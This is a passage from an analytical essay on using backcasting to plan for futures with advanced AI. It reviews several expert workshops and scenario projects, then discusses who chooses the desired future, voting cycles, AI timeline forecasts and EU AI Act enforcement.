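or about 51 percent. If the three pathways share four of their seven steps, this drops to about 36 percent, because a failure at any shared step ends all three. People might also reach the goal by a route that nobody wrote down.

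The story can therefore lead a planner to overestimate how likely her pathway is. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps can also lead her to conclude that her goal is hopeless, when the result applies only to that one route.

Backing up every step would help her more than adding a second complete pathway. A second pathway would raise her chance from 21 to 38 percent. If she instead finds a backup for each step, with its own independent 80 percent chance, each step becomes 96 percent likely and the whole pathway about 75 percent. She may not have time or money for seven backups, and some steps, such as passing the law, may have no real substitute. But even a few would help, and a backcast is a good way to find where they are needed.

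### From student essays to societies

Most of these experiments tested people planning their own work over hours or weeks. A student who plans an essay controls nearly every step, so extra motivation can improve the result directly. Someone planning a testing body may be just as motivated but still needs legislators to vote for the bill. Wiese and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether planning backward works for groups.

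Wiese and colleagues' explanation for the effect may not carry over to AI either. They think people have a familiar script for getting ready for a date, and that reversing the order disrupts it and draws attention to things the script leaves out. Nobody has a familiar script for making advanced AI safe, so there may be little to disrupt. On the other hand, the researchers expect backward planning to help most with distant projects, because people picture those in the simplest terms. Their data hardly support this. The effect was slightly stronger for longer deadlines in the third experiment but not in the fourth, and all those deadlines were within a month.

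The finding most likely to carry over is that people underestimate how long things take, since large organisations do this too. Wiese and colleagues describe a remedy that can be used when planning in either direction, which is to base the estimate on how long similar projects took. A planner who has allowed three years for the law on AI testing could look up how long legislators took to create regulators for medicines and aviation. Comparable projects are often hard to find, but even a rough comparison would be better than judging the estimate by how smoothly the steps fit together.

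In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reviewed 30 structured methods and kept six that suited their purpose, including backcasting. They then chose two others for their workshops, so the study provides no evidence for or against backcasting. They used the Futures Wheel, in which participants start from a trend and repeatedly ask what would happen next, and Empathy Mapping, in which participants consider what a particular person affected by the AI would see, think and feel.

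Researchers could fill the gap by borrowing the design of the torpedo experiment. They would pick a regulator whose history is well documented but unfamiliar to the participants, describe the situation before it existed, and randomly assign teams to plan its creation backward or forward. Judges who did not know each team's method would count how many of the historical obstacles and decisions the team had identified. They would also need to credit workable steps that the founders never took, since the regulator could have been created in other ways.

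## What have backcasts of AI futures found?

Very few groups have backcast a future with advanced AI. Researchers in Hungary who searched the leading journals found no earlier backcasting project on AI in general, and only a few in which AI was one factor among several. Their own panel and three later workshops provide enough detail to judge which missing steps, conflicts and decision points working back from an AI future exposes. A fifth project, a pair of scenarios called AI Pathways, looks much like a backcast, although its writers may never have worked backward.

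### Two utopias for 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held in Washington on 12 June 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it with the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present decisions. Twelve people, including executives, technologists and two former members of Congress, spent seven hours on two scenarios for 2045.

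The organisers supplied both pictures because the participants had no shared vision and no time to develop one. In "Rising Choir", two humanoid robots per person do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. An AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. collects the opinions of billions of people, who use it to decide on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works ten hours a week.

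Two groups each took one scenario and imagined that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had, to most people's surprise, allowed humanity to flourish. The facilitators asked what key actions people had taken between 2025 and 2030, and which surprises had helped or hindered them. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed someone from each group about the "book". Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, investment booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then reworked their pathways.

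In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly criticized the scenario. They doubted that V.O.I.C.E. would give enough weight to expert knowledge, or that countries with different rules on data and free speech would share one platform. They also questioned the twentyfold growth, since new technology has not always raised productivity.

Some arithmetic helps to assess that last doubt. To grow twentyfold in twenty years, the economy would have to grow by an average of about 16 percent a year (20^(1/20) ≈ 1.16), slightly faster than in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. If "two for each person" applies to the whole world, people would also have to build about 19 billion robots by 2045. That is nearly a billion a year, or about ten times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. They would need to build the factories and power supply first, and a backcaster could have asked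 by when. The Tyndall team found its conflict over aviation by adding up figures in this way, but Lempert and colleagues report no such calculation.

The Singularis group produced the clearest pathway of the day. Patients with chronic diseases or disabilities ask for AI augmentation as a treatment, regulators approve it, and later versions go well beyond treating the original condition. Participants asked who would decide which people could be augmented, and what would happen if some used their new abilities to become better criminals. They compared the problem with sport, where athletes may control their diet strictly but may not take growth hormone. The pathway does well on all three parts of the test because it has ordered steps, a conflict over who benefits, and a potential decision point, when a regulator first receives an application for a device that enhances healthy people.

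### Did history help?

After lunch, the Rising Choir group discussed rebuilding twentieth-century institutions. They imagined an economic or political shock that provokes a backlash and spreads new values, after which people use technology to decentralise power. The Singularis group turned to regulation. They complained that governments have few sources of technical advice outside the large AI companies, and that universities cannot afford even to reproduce those companies' results. They also suspected large companies of proposing licences for AI in order to capture the regulator. These complaints exposed a missing step, since a government needs its own technical staff before it can run the flexible regulation the group wanted.

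Lempert and colleagues credit the historical cases with widening the discussion, but acknowledge that they did no formal evaluation. The discussion could also have widened because, by the afternoon, participants had already voiced their objections, heard from the other group and been told to revise their work. They had also received 30 pages on the cases before the workshop, so anyone who had read them already knew the history during the morning session. Lempert and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing workshops that use the cases with workshops that don't.

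A fair comparison would have to measure more than breadth, because the narrower morning session produced the only pathway with a clear sequence. The closing discussion produced themes such as balancing innovation with the public good and cooperating across borders, which don't specify who has to do what.

The organisers also excluded existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) so that participants could concentrate on how AI might lead to a good future. This was reasonable for a one-day event, but it removed some of the most important steps from the backcasts. In the Singularis scenario, people still face existential risks from AI in 2045, so they must have kept very powerful systems from causing a catastrophe for twenty years. Nobody at the workshop had to explain how. The question doesn't arise in Rising Choir, where AI never became AGI, partly because regulators prevented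 it, but it would take another long backcast to explain how regulators gained that much power.

### Preconditions with no causes

In *Artifical intelligence serving the future. Results of the backcasting workshop with experts*, Köves, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) asked AI experts in Hungary to write their own vision of what they would like AI to be in 2060 and to identify the steps that would lead there. Sixteen experts took part in the summer of 2022, according to Corvinus University of Budapest.

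The panel met for two one-day workshops. In the first workshop, participants wrote short headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into a single vision, which participants reviewed before the second. There, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas, then chose steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025.

The experts wanted AI to serve people and nature together, in largely self-governing communities where nobody has to use it. The researchers then turned the panel's reasoning into a systems map, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a factor to something it influences. Ten arrows lead directly to individual well-being, which the panel treated as the purpose of the system. Several others lead to ecological sustainability, social justice, social well-being and social resilience.

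Other factors have arrows leading out of them but none leading in. The researchers call these preconditions:

- People respect the Earth's capacity to regenerate.
- Solutions range from no technology at all to very complex technology.
- People continue to oversee how AI develops, for example through communities of experts.
- Knowledge of how AI works is open to everyone.
- People can take part in collective decisions.
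- Society rewards useful activities that are not paid work today.

Everything else on the map depends on these conditions, but the map shows no pathway to them.

Any map must leave some factors without a cause, which is reasonable for factors that already exist. Public participation partly does, but society does not yet reward most unpaid work, and human oversight is the factor planners should least take for granted, because the experts expected AI to become fully capable of developing itself. The researchers drew the map themselves, so some of the gaps could be theirs. However, they used the panel's goals and steps as well as its vision, so a step that would have secured human oversight should have appeared on the map as an arrow.

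Working back from a single precondition shows how much is missing from the map. To oversee AI in 2060, experts would need access to the systems, a way to understand systems that improve themselves, and the legal power to stop them. Someone would have to give them that power, probably over the objections of the companies that own the systems. The planner soon arrives at something like the independent testing body, which had an eight-year critical path. The map is still useful, because anyone can circle the factors with no incoming arrows and ask who would produce each one, and by when.

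The panel did notice some conflicts. AI can help protect nature, but it also uses energy and raw materials. Most participants also agreed that people can share the benefits of AI fairly only if the profit motive loses its dominance. The vision would then conflict with the interests of most companies that build AI. But the map includes only factors, not actors, so it cannot show who would resist the change or how they could stop it.

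The panel's dates, 2025 and 2040, were too far apart to be as helpful as they look. For anyone using the plan in December 2026, the first date would have passed and the second would be more than thirteen years away. The panel also missed the chance to address a decision that was still open. All the participants were European, and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act when they met in the summer of 2022, but they didn't discuss European regulation.

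### Agreement on the vision, conflict over the actions

The Hungarian experts assumed openness, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger group's attempt to work out what openness would involve. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them from universities. After a day of talks, participants split into groups of seven to nine for three sessions. They first described the world they wanted in ten years, then listed actions that could lead there, and finally identified questions for researchers. The organisers did not aim for consensus, because it can suppress minority views.

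The groups readily agreed on a vision of shared prosperity, human rights, personal control over data, democratic governance of AI and a healthy environment. Disagreements appeared when they turned to actions. Some participants proposed a "Safe harbor for open developers", which would protect people who release open models from legal penalties. Others proposed a "Liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms". One group produced both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".

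Among the AI exercises, this is the best evidence that moving from a vision to actions exposes conflicts that were not apparent in the vision, but the participants may not have noticed all of them. Smith and colleagues identified the conflicts mainly by finding proposals that were hard to reconcile, and seldom from open disagreement. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped to run the workshop. A facilitator could have put the two cards about liability side by side and asked the group what each side would give up.

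A legislature could compromise in this case by protecting developers who test a model properly before releasing it and holding the rest liable. Someone would then have to define proper testing, which is another step missing from the plan.

Another, less visible conflict is between the proposals for withdrawing a model and the calls for more openness. Once people have downloaded a model's trained parameters, its developer cannot take back the copies, so anyone with the power to withdraw a model has to use it before the parameters are released.

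Some workshop participants treated openness mainly as a matter of releasing more models and data. Others replied that most people could not use them without training, computing power and support, which supporters of openness can overlook. A government that paid only for the release could meet its target for open models even if few people outside large companies used them.

The proposed actions fall under eight headings, including standards, public infrastructure, funding and governance, with no dates or sequence, though some depend on others. Participants wanted governments to build a "public option" for AI, which needs public computing power and a budget to pay for it. They also wanted public buyers to demand model documentation and environmental disclosures, which would work better once evaluators had agreed on standards. Procurement is the closest thing to a decision point on the list,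 because an official has to choose every time a government buys an AI system. But participants didn't say which government should change its rules first, or when.

### Working back from futures nobody chose

*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day exercise at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. Unusually, the 21 experts did not begin with a future they wanted.

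On the first day, they explored futures for 2045 that differed in four ways: whether countries coordinate their rules on AI, whether companies or governments lead research, whether AI's abilities accelerate or level off, and whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The organisers picked two of the sixteen possible combinations. In the fast future, companies lead, AI accelerates and many people lose their jobs. In the slow future, governments lead, AI levels off and most people work alongside it. The organisers gave the fast future good international coordination and the slow one poor coordination so that neither would be a simple utopia or dystopia.

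On the second day, participants worked back to the policies that would give Europe an excellent AI ecosystem in each of these worlds. They were thus planning for a desired goal within a world that was not itself desired. Aires Gomes and colleagues admit that this was hard to think through. In the fast future, the group first had to decide whether the EU still existed and whether anything was still scarce.

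Participants had the most trouble with redistribution. They could not agree on what a government would share out, and suggested money, computing power, personal AI agents and ownership of robots. They proposed taxes on windfall profits, a basic income paid for by a tax on robots, and public investment in AI companies through pension funds. Participants objected to each idea over who would run it and at what level. One said that "governments might be less trusted than companies". The backcast for office workers therefore also requires that people trust the agency paying them enough to let it redistribute on a huge scale. Some participants also doubted that governments could act before AI had displaced large numbers of workers.

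The group ended up sorting its policies for the fast future by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Relatively easy, short-term | Tax incentives for companies to retrain staff; data quality standards for each sector |
| Harder, short-term | Representation for workers in all professions; measuring well-being as well as productivity |
| Hard, long-term | Redistributing productivity gains; shorter working hours |

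This list is more candid than most workshops produce, but it would be a mistake to use it as a schedule. If redistribution takes longest to set up, it probably has to start first. A government that worked down the list could spend years on tax incentives and leave the policy that most needed an early start until last. The easy measures also don't obviously lead to the hard ones, since a company that receives a tax break for retraining is no closer to sharing its profits.

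Aires Gomes and colleagues concluded that both futures would need effective public procurement, a say for workers, and policies that adapt to evidence. Steps that both futures need are worth taking before anyone knows which one is coming. The result is stronger because the organisers chose futures that differed on all four counts. But both groups worked toward the same goal, with similar prompts about investment, research, talent, jobs and inequality, so the exercise may have produced some of the overlap.

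### Was AI Pathways worked backward?

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit whose Existential Hope programme had supplied the original version of Rising Choir, published AI Pathways in August 2025. It consists of two scenarios, both set in 2035 according to the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*. In the first, developers build Tool AI, the powerful but controllable systems that Aguirre favours, and get many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the second, "d/acc", technology is decentralised, democratic and defensive, and communities run much of their own infrastructure.

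The institute's account of how Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios mentions expert interviews and several rounds of feedback, but not working backward. The institute knows the method, since Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists a separate Foresight course that teaches backcasting to people designing their own scenarios for 2035. Parts of the d/acc scenario look back from the future, explaining for example that cheaper technology and new sources of revenue "made distributed systems profitable". But a writer can tell a story in the past tense without deriving any step from the end state. On this evidence, AI Pathways is better described as a pair of detailed scenarios than as a backcast.

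Still, unlike the four backcasts, Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* has public forecasting questions tied to its scenarios. The institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to turn key milestones in each scenario into questions that anyone can forecast. According to *AI Pathways*, the questions remain open until 2030. If forecasters give a milestone a very low probability, a planner learns early which part of the pathway is weakest. She also knows that the world has left that path if a milestone's date passes without it being reached. Any backcast with dated steps could use the same check.

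Readers' comments on the launch post partly served as a backcast. One reader pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store the several days' worth of electricity that the d/acc communities might need when the grid fails, so cheap storage may be a missing step.

The comments also showed that the Tool AI scenario may postpone a decision about building AGI. Nearly all the experts interviewed for the scenario preferred this future, "at least for the near term". This surprised the same reader, because only one of 39 people in his own survey of an online forum had voted to ban AI agents. A reply from the project suggested that the experts saw Tool AI mostly as a temporary stage, which leaves open building AGI once society is better prepared. Someone would then have to decide when society is ready, while developers who could profit from AGI pushed for an early date.

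### The problem inside the starting point

A gap in most of these exercises is that their end states already include a solution to the problem of keeping advanced AI under control. Participants could therefore plan for jobs, voting or public services without asking how anyone had solved it. In Rising Choir, AI never becomes AGI. In the fast CEPS future, international coordination keeps AGI under control, and in the slow one AGI never arrives. The Hungarian experts assumed that people would go on overseeing AI that can develop itself, and Tool AI has limited agency by definition.

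Working backward should lead a group to the question of control, because control has to come before everything else in the end state, but the participants took it for granted. A facilitator could prevent this by listing the end state's assumptions about AI and backcasting each one separately.

The table applies the three-part test to all five projects.

| Exercise | Steps found | Conflicts found | Decision points found | Main omission |
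|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington workshop, Lempert and colleagues | From medical treatment to enhancement; technical staff for governments | Who gets enhanced; whether licensing serves large companies | Where to draw the line between treatment and enhancement (undated) | How people avoid an AI catastrophe |
| Hungarian panel, Köves and colleagues | Steps for 2025, 2040 and 2050 | Profit against shared benefits; AI's use of resources against protecting nature | Target years, but no mention of EU regulation | What would produce the preconditions |
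| Openness workshop, Smith and colleagues | Training, computing power and support, as well as open models | Legal protection against liability; compulsory against conditional openness | Public procurement (undated) | The order and timing of the actions |
| CEPS exercise, Aires Gomes and colleagues | A trusted institution to redistribute income; steps common to both futures | What to redistribute, and who should do it | Whether to start redistribution before mass job losses (undated) | A route from the easy policies to the hard ones |
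| AI Pathways, Foresight Institute | Milestones that forecasters can check | Communities that can afford backup systems against those that cannot | When to move beyond Tool AI (raised in comments) | Any sign of working backward |

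## Who chooses the desired future?

RAND's organisers gave their participants two finished futures, while the Hungarian panel wrote its own. John Robinson's 1990 procedure left analysts free to set the goals, but he later changed his mind. In a 2003 article, "Future Subjunctive", he argued for "second-generation" backcasting, in which participants work out what they want during the exercise, as they learn what each choice would involve.

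Advocates of participation usually make three arguments for it. People have more reason to accept a goal that will change their lives if they helped to choose it. They also know things that analysts don't; for example, a nurse can explain why her ward would ignore an AI system's advice. And people who helped to write a plan may feel committed to it and promote it in their own organisations.

These reasons call for different participants. Legitimacy requires a cross-section of the public, knowledge requires people with relevant experience, and commitment requires people with money or authority. A workshop of twelve is unlikely to include all of them. Pesch and Quist point out that backcasters mostly don't claim to represent the public. Backcasters invite a range of people to test whether a design would survive criticism from different parts of society, and to help get it adopted. That is reasonable,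 but organisers with this aim should not present the result as what society wants.

### What organisers still control

Robinson tested his approach in the Georgia Basin, on Canada's west coast. Environment Canada describes a five-year, $6 million project to help residents plan a sustainable future at a time when many felt alienated from large systems.

*Sustainability as a Problem of Design* (Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues, 2006) describes QUEST, a computer model that the researchers designed to feel like a game. Participants first picked the global scenario they thought most likely, because one region cannot choose the world economy. They then chose the regional future they preferred over the next 40 years, including where to build homes and how people would travel. The model calculated the consequences, and participants could revise their choices if they disliked the results.

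Some of the researchers worried that participants would choose an unsustainable future. The team argued about whether people could pick the "wrong" scenario and decided to let them judge for themselves, but recognised that the structure of QUEST strongly influenced their judgement. For example, the researchers struggled to model poverty, inequality and crime because nobody understood the causes well enough. A participant who cared most about crime could say so, but could not see how her choices would affect it.

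Time restricted the choice further. Groups debated six to ten decisions, and each run of the model took about four minutes. Eight decisions with three options each would allow 3^8, or 6,561, possible futures, but a half-day workshop rarely got beyond one collective scenario and a revision or two. The first combination a group tried therefore had a large advantage. The researchers had hoped to build a big database of public preferences but ended up with a few dozen scenarios.

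Most AI workshops have not used a model, but their organisers have similar power. In Hungary, the researchers set the themes and decided how to merge the panel's headlines into one vision. Someone who reads only the final vision cannot tell which ideas were left out. Organisers could easily fix this by publishing the discarded headlines alongside it.

### The people on the AI panels

Pesch and Quist divide possible participants into the general public, stakeholders and experts, and find no settled rule for choosing among them. Organisers often use the "snowball" method, in which each participant suggests others. It is quick, but it tends to produce a group of people who already know one another.

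All the Hungarian experts were white, and all but one were men. The researchers had tried to recruit a more diverse panel and did get a mix of people from business, universities and civil society. They say the panel's make-up reflects who works on AI in Hungary.

An April 2025 Pew Research Center survey suggests the gender imbalance could matter. Among AI experts in the United States, 63 percent of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of women. Hungarian experts may not be divided in the same way, but a panel with one woman could not have revealed such a divide.

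The panel mentioned bias, inequality and cultural differences without discussing them in detail. It left out China's social credit system and said little about human enhancement or virtual environments. The researchers blame a lack of time, but that doesn't explain why the panel dropped these topics rather than others.

Most of RAND's twelve participants already had a connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute, often through an advisory board. The group had some political range, with one former member of Congress from each main party. But in describing the participants, Lempert and colleagues mention nobody who was there to speak for workers or patients. That gap is striking because one group's pathway began with patients asking for AI augmentation as a treatment. A disabled participant might have objected to treating disability as the first step toward enhancement, or asked who would maintain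 an implant after its maker went bankrupt. Lempert and colleagues recommend inviting ordinary citizens and people from marginalised communities next time.

Human enhancement hardly came up in Hungary, but it dominated one of RAND's two groups because RAND's staff had written it into the scenario. Inviting different people would therefore not be enough to let participants choose the desired future if the organisers kept writing it for them.

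### Asking a wider public

Lempert and colleagues also suggest a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts and agree on recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, with 60 people meeting over three weekends. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public before and after it discusses an issue. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in 2023, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. In 2025 the lab began a similar forum on AI agents with companies including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

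These samples are far more representative than the expert panels, but sponsors still choose the topic. The company forums dealt mainly with how chatbots and agents should behave, a much narrower question than what kind of society people want to live in.

Merging the answers is also difficult with a large group. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The two organizations built the final list from statements that had support across opinion groups. A backcaster who used this method would discard the disagreements she most needs to know about, though it is a sensible way to write rules for a single product.

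Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. In Pew's 2025 results, 17 percent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. But just over half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. A British survey published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it.

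The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64 percent of Americans wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never to build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it had an interest in the result, but Pew also found that most Americans worried regulation would be too weak.

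The surveys reveal more about the restraints people want than about the society they hope for. Someone who wants strict safety tests might also want a ten-hour working week, or a secure full-time job. Many people may not have considered the question yet. Anthropic's survey found that few US workers expect AI to be able to do most of their current work by 2030, so most have had little reason to imagine life afterwards. Planners would learn more from a survey in which people ranked descriptions of several complete futures.

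### When the majority goes in circles

Even perfect information about what people want may not produce a single vision. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and wants governments to halt or strictly limit its development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants faster progress and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to help shape technology and be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison covers only one text from each camp, so it shows how far apart the visions are but not how many people hold them.

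Suppose a workshop considers three futures loosely based on these texts: a worldwide halt (A), local control over which AI systems to accept (B), and acceleration (C). The participants form three equal groups. Their rankings are invented, but each has a plausible motive.

| Group | Ranking | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Fears a catastrophe and thinks local refusals would at least slow AI down |
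| 2 | B, C, A | Wants decisions made nearby and distrusts a global authority most of all |
| 3 | C, A, B | Wants growth and thinks a halt would be easier to reverse than thousands of local bans |

In a workshop with three groups of equal size, groups 1 and 3 prefer a halt to local control, groups 1 and 2 prefer local control to acceleration, and groups 2 and 3 prefer acceleration to a halt. Whichever future the workshop adopts, two-thirds of the participants would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

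A facilitator could produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. If she starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, A wins overall, and if she starts with C against A, B does. She may not realise that she has decided the outcome. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because each future gets three points in total.

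Cycles like this need not be common. If voters were equally likely to hold any ranking, a large group choosing among three options would produce one about 9 percent of the time. There would be no cycle if everyone judged the futures only by how fast AI develops, because local control would then lie between a halt and acceleration, and nobody would rank it last. Group 3 ranks it last because it also cares whether a policy can be reversed. AI raises questions about speed, power and income at once, so people are less likely to judge its futures on a single scale.

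Discussion can help. In 2013, the philosopher Christian List and colleagues found that deliberative polls tended to bring people's rankings closer to a single scale, particularly on less familiar issues. Participants still disagreed, but more of them shared a view of what the dispute was about. After the discussion, an organiser can check for a cycle by asking everyone to rank the futures privately, then comparing each pair of futures before writing a vision.

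### What a divided group can agree on

If the check reveals a cycle, or just a deep split, the group can backcast from several visions and look for steps they share. This takes longer, and in the Dutch exercises it may have left each vision with too few supporters. The group could also use principles instead, but it would still have to settle how to apply them. Saglietti and colleagues see backcasting generally moving from steering toward a fixed end to negotiating among several possible ends.

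Groups can also keep their different visions and agree only on what to do next. All three groups in the example might support paying for independent tests of AI models. Supporters of a halt need the tests to know when to lift it, supporters of local control need them to decide what to accept, and supporters of acceleration expect good results to reassure the public. But their agreement could end when a model first fails a test, because they never settled who may act on the result. When they agree to the tests, they should write down that question and each side's answer.

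For an urgent problem, agreeing on next steps seems the best of these options, as long as the group also backcasts from each vision to check that no step rules it out. Tests would probably pass this check, but a treaty banning new models for 20 years would not.

### Consensus or recorded dissent?

Pesch and Quist warn that participants may appear to share a vision when they agree only on its wording. They also see a benefit in vagueness, because the term "sustainable development" helped environmentalists and industry work together even though each understood it differently. A vague goal can bring people together, but a planner cannot work back from it until somebody makes it precise, which is likely to expose the hidden disagreement.

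In *Making a difference*, Van de Kerkhof (2006) questions the usual preference for consensus in environmental policy-making. Her example is COOL, a Dutch project in which stakeholders discussed how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 50 to 80 percent by 2050. Its organisers designed it for deliberation, in which participants examine one another's arguments without having to agree.

In *A dialogue approach*, van de Kerkhof describes how researchers combined backcasting with a repertory grid, an interview that brings out the criteria people use to compare options. Typically, an interviewer names three options and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Given a payroll tax, a robot tax and public shares in AI companies, one person might pair the two taxes because a later government could repeal them. Another might pair the robot tax with the shares because both take money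 from the owners of AI, while a payroll tax falls on employment. These two people could vote for the same policy and still disagree about how to design it. Van de Kerkhof found that the grid helped integrate the backcasting results and develop criteria for climate policy, though she thought both methods needed improvement.

Recording dissent also has drawbacks. A minister who dislikes a plan can quote the minority and ignore everyone else, and a long list of objections doesn't show which ones matter. Organisers can reduce both problems by reporting how many people hold each objection, which step it concerns and what would change their minds. A sponsor who needs a clear mandate may still prefer consensus, but a report without conflicts is a poor result for a backcast meant to expose them.

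### People who cannot attend

Inviting more people does not by itself give them more power. *Envisioning futures of African agriculture* warns that participatory futures methods can entrench unequal power relations by obscuring them. For example, a workshop in Washington might invite a worker in Nairobi who labels data for American AI companies. If her employer's largest client is also in the room, she may agree to a vision she dislikes, and the organisers will then report that data workers supported it. Letting such workers meet separately first, and recording their views anonymously, would give them a better chance to object.

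People not yet born cannot take part, and those alive now may not think that far ahead. Participants in the Georgia Basin told the researchers that a hundred years was too far ahead to interest them. To address this problem, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents in 2015 to plan as if they were living there in 2060. These residents set different priorities from those who spoke as themselves. Role-play can therefore broaden a discussion, although participants are still guessing what their descendants will want.

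Many of the people who will live with AI in 2035 are children now, so organisers can ask them directly. The Georgia Basin team put a video version of QUEST in a science museum, where about 18,000 people played it, most of them from elementary schools. For those born later, a planner can at least mark the steps that nobody could undo, such as releasing a model's parameters, and ask for a majority larger than two-thirds before anyone takes them. None of the three futures in the voting example would have won such a majority, so the status quo would have continued. That protects later generations only if the effects of waiting can be undone.

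## What happens when AI changes faster than the plan?

Robinson proposed backcasting for changes that take 20 to 100 years. Over that long a period, most of what a society owns wears out. The Tyndall planners had 48 years. A power station may run for 40 years and a car for 15, so they could expect Britain to replace nearly all its power stations once and its cars about three times. They mostly had to influence what people bought next. A government can also rewrite its laws several times in half a century. A planner with two years has to work with the equipment, laws and officials that already exist.

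AI can also change during the planning itself. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of scenarios for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025, and had to keep revising them as AI changed.

### How soon do forecasters expect transformative AI?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In November 2026 the group concluded that something similar would probably happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so capable that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before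 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

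These forecasts can change quickly, which makes it hard to set deadlines by them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one forecaster's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The sharp revision came three months later.

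Other forecasters expect much slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply about a one in five chance by 2039. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a panel that also sees limits to scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them with more computing power.

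Recent results favour forecasters who expected AI capabilities to improve quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that most expected slower progress than occurred. For example, the institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey had closed, a model had already reached the three-hour mark. But Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

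This fits the argument that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He accepts that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because companies take time to adopt new technology. He makes an exception for a future break with past trends, such as AI that improves itself, though he is not very worried about it. Economists seem to reason similarly. In a survey described in Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, they gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but barely raised their growth forecasts.

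A planner should therefore set different deadlines for different goals. An independent testing body has to be ready by the time a developer builds a dangerous model, and forecasters who expected faster progress have been more accurate on that kind of question. Payments for displaced office workers don't have to be ready until employers replace people in large numbers, which could be years later.

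### How long do institutions take?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, legislators took more than three years to pass it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models took effect a year later. But the Commission could not investigate or fine those companies until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), five years and three months after it proposed the Act.

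The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations as the technology changed.

The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August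 2*).

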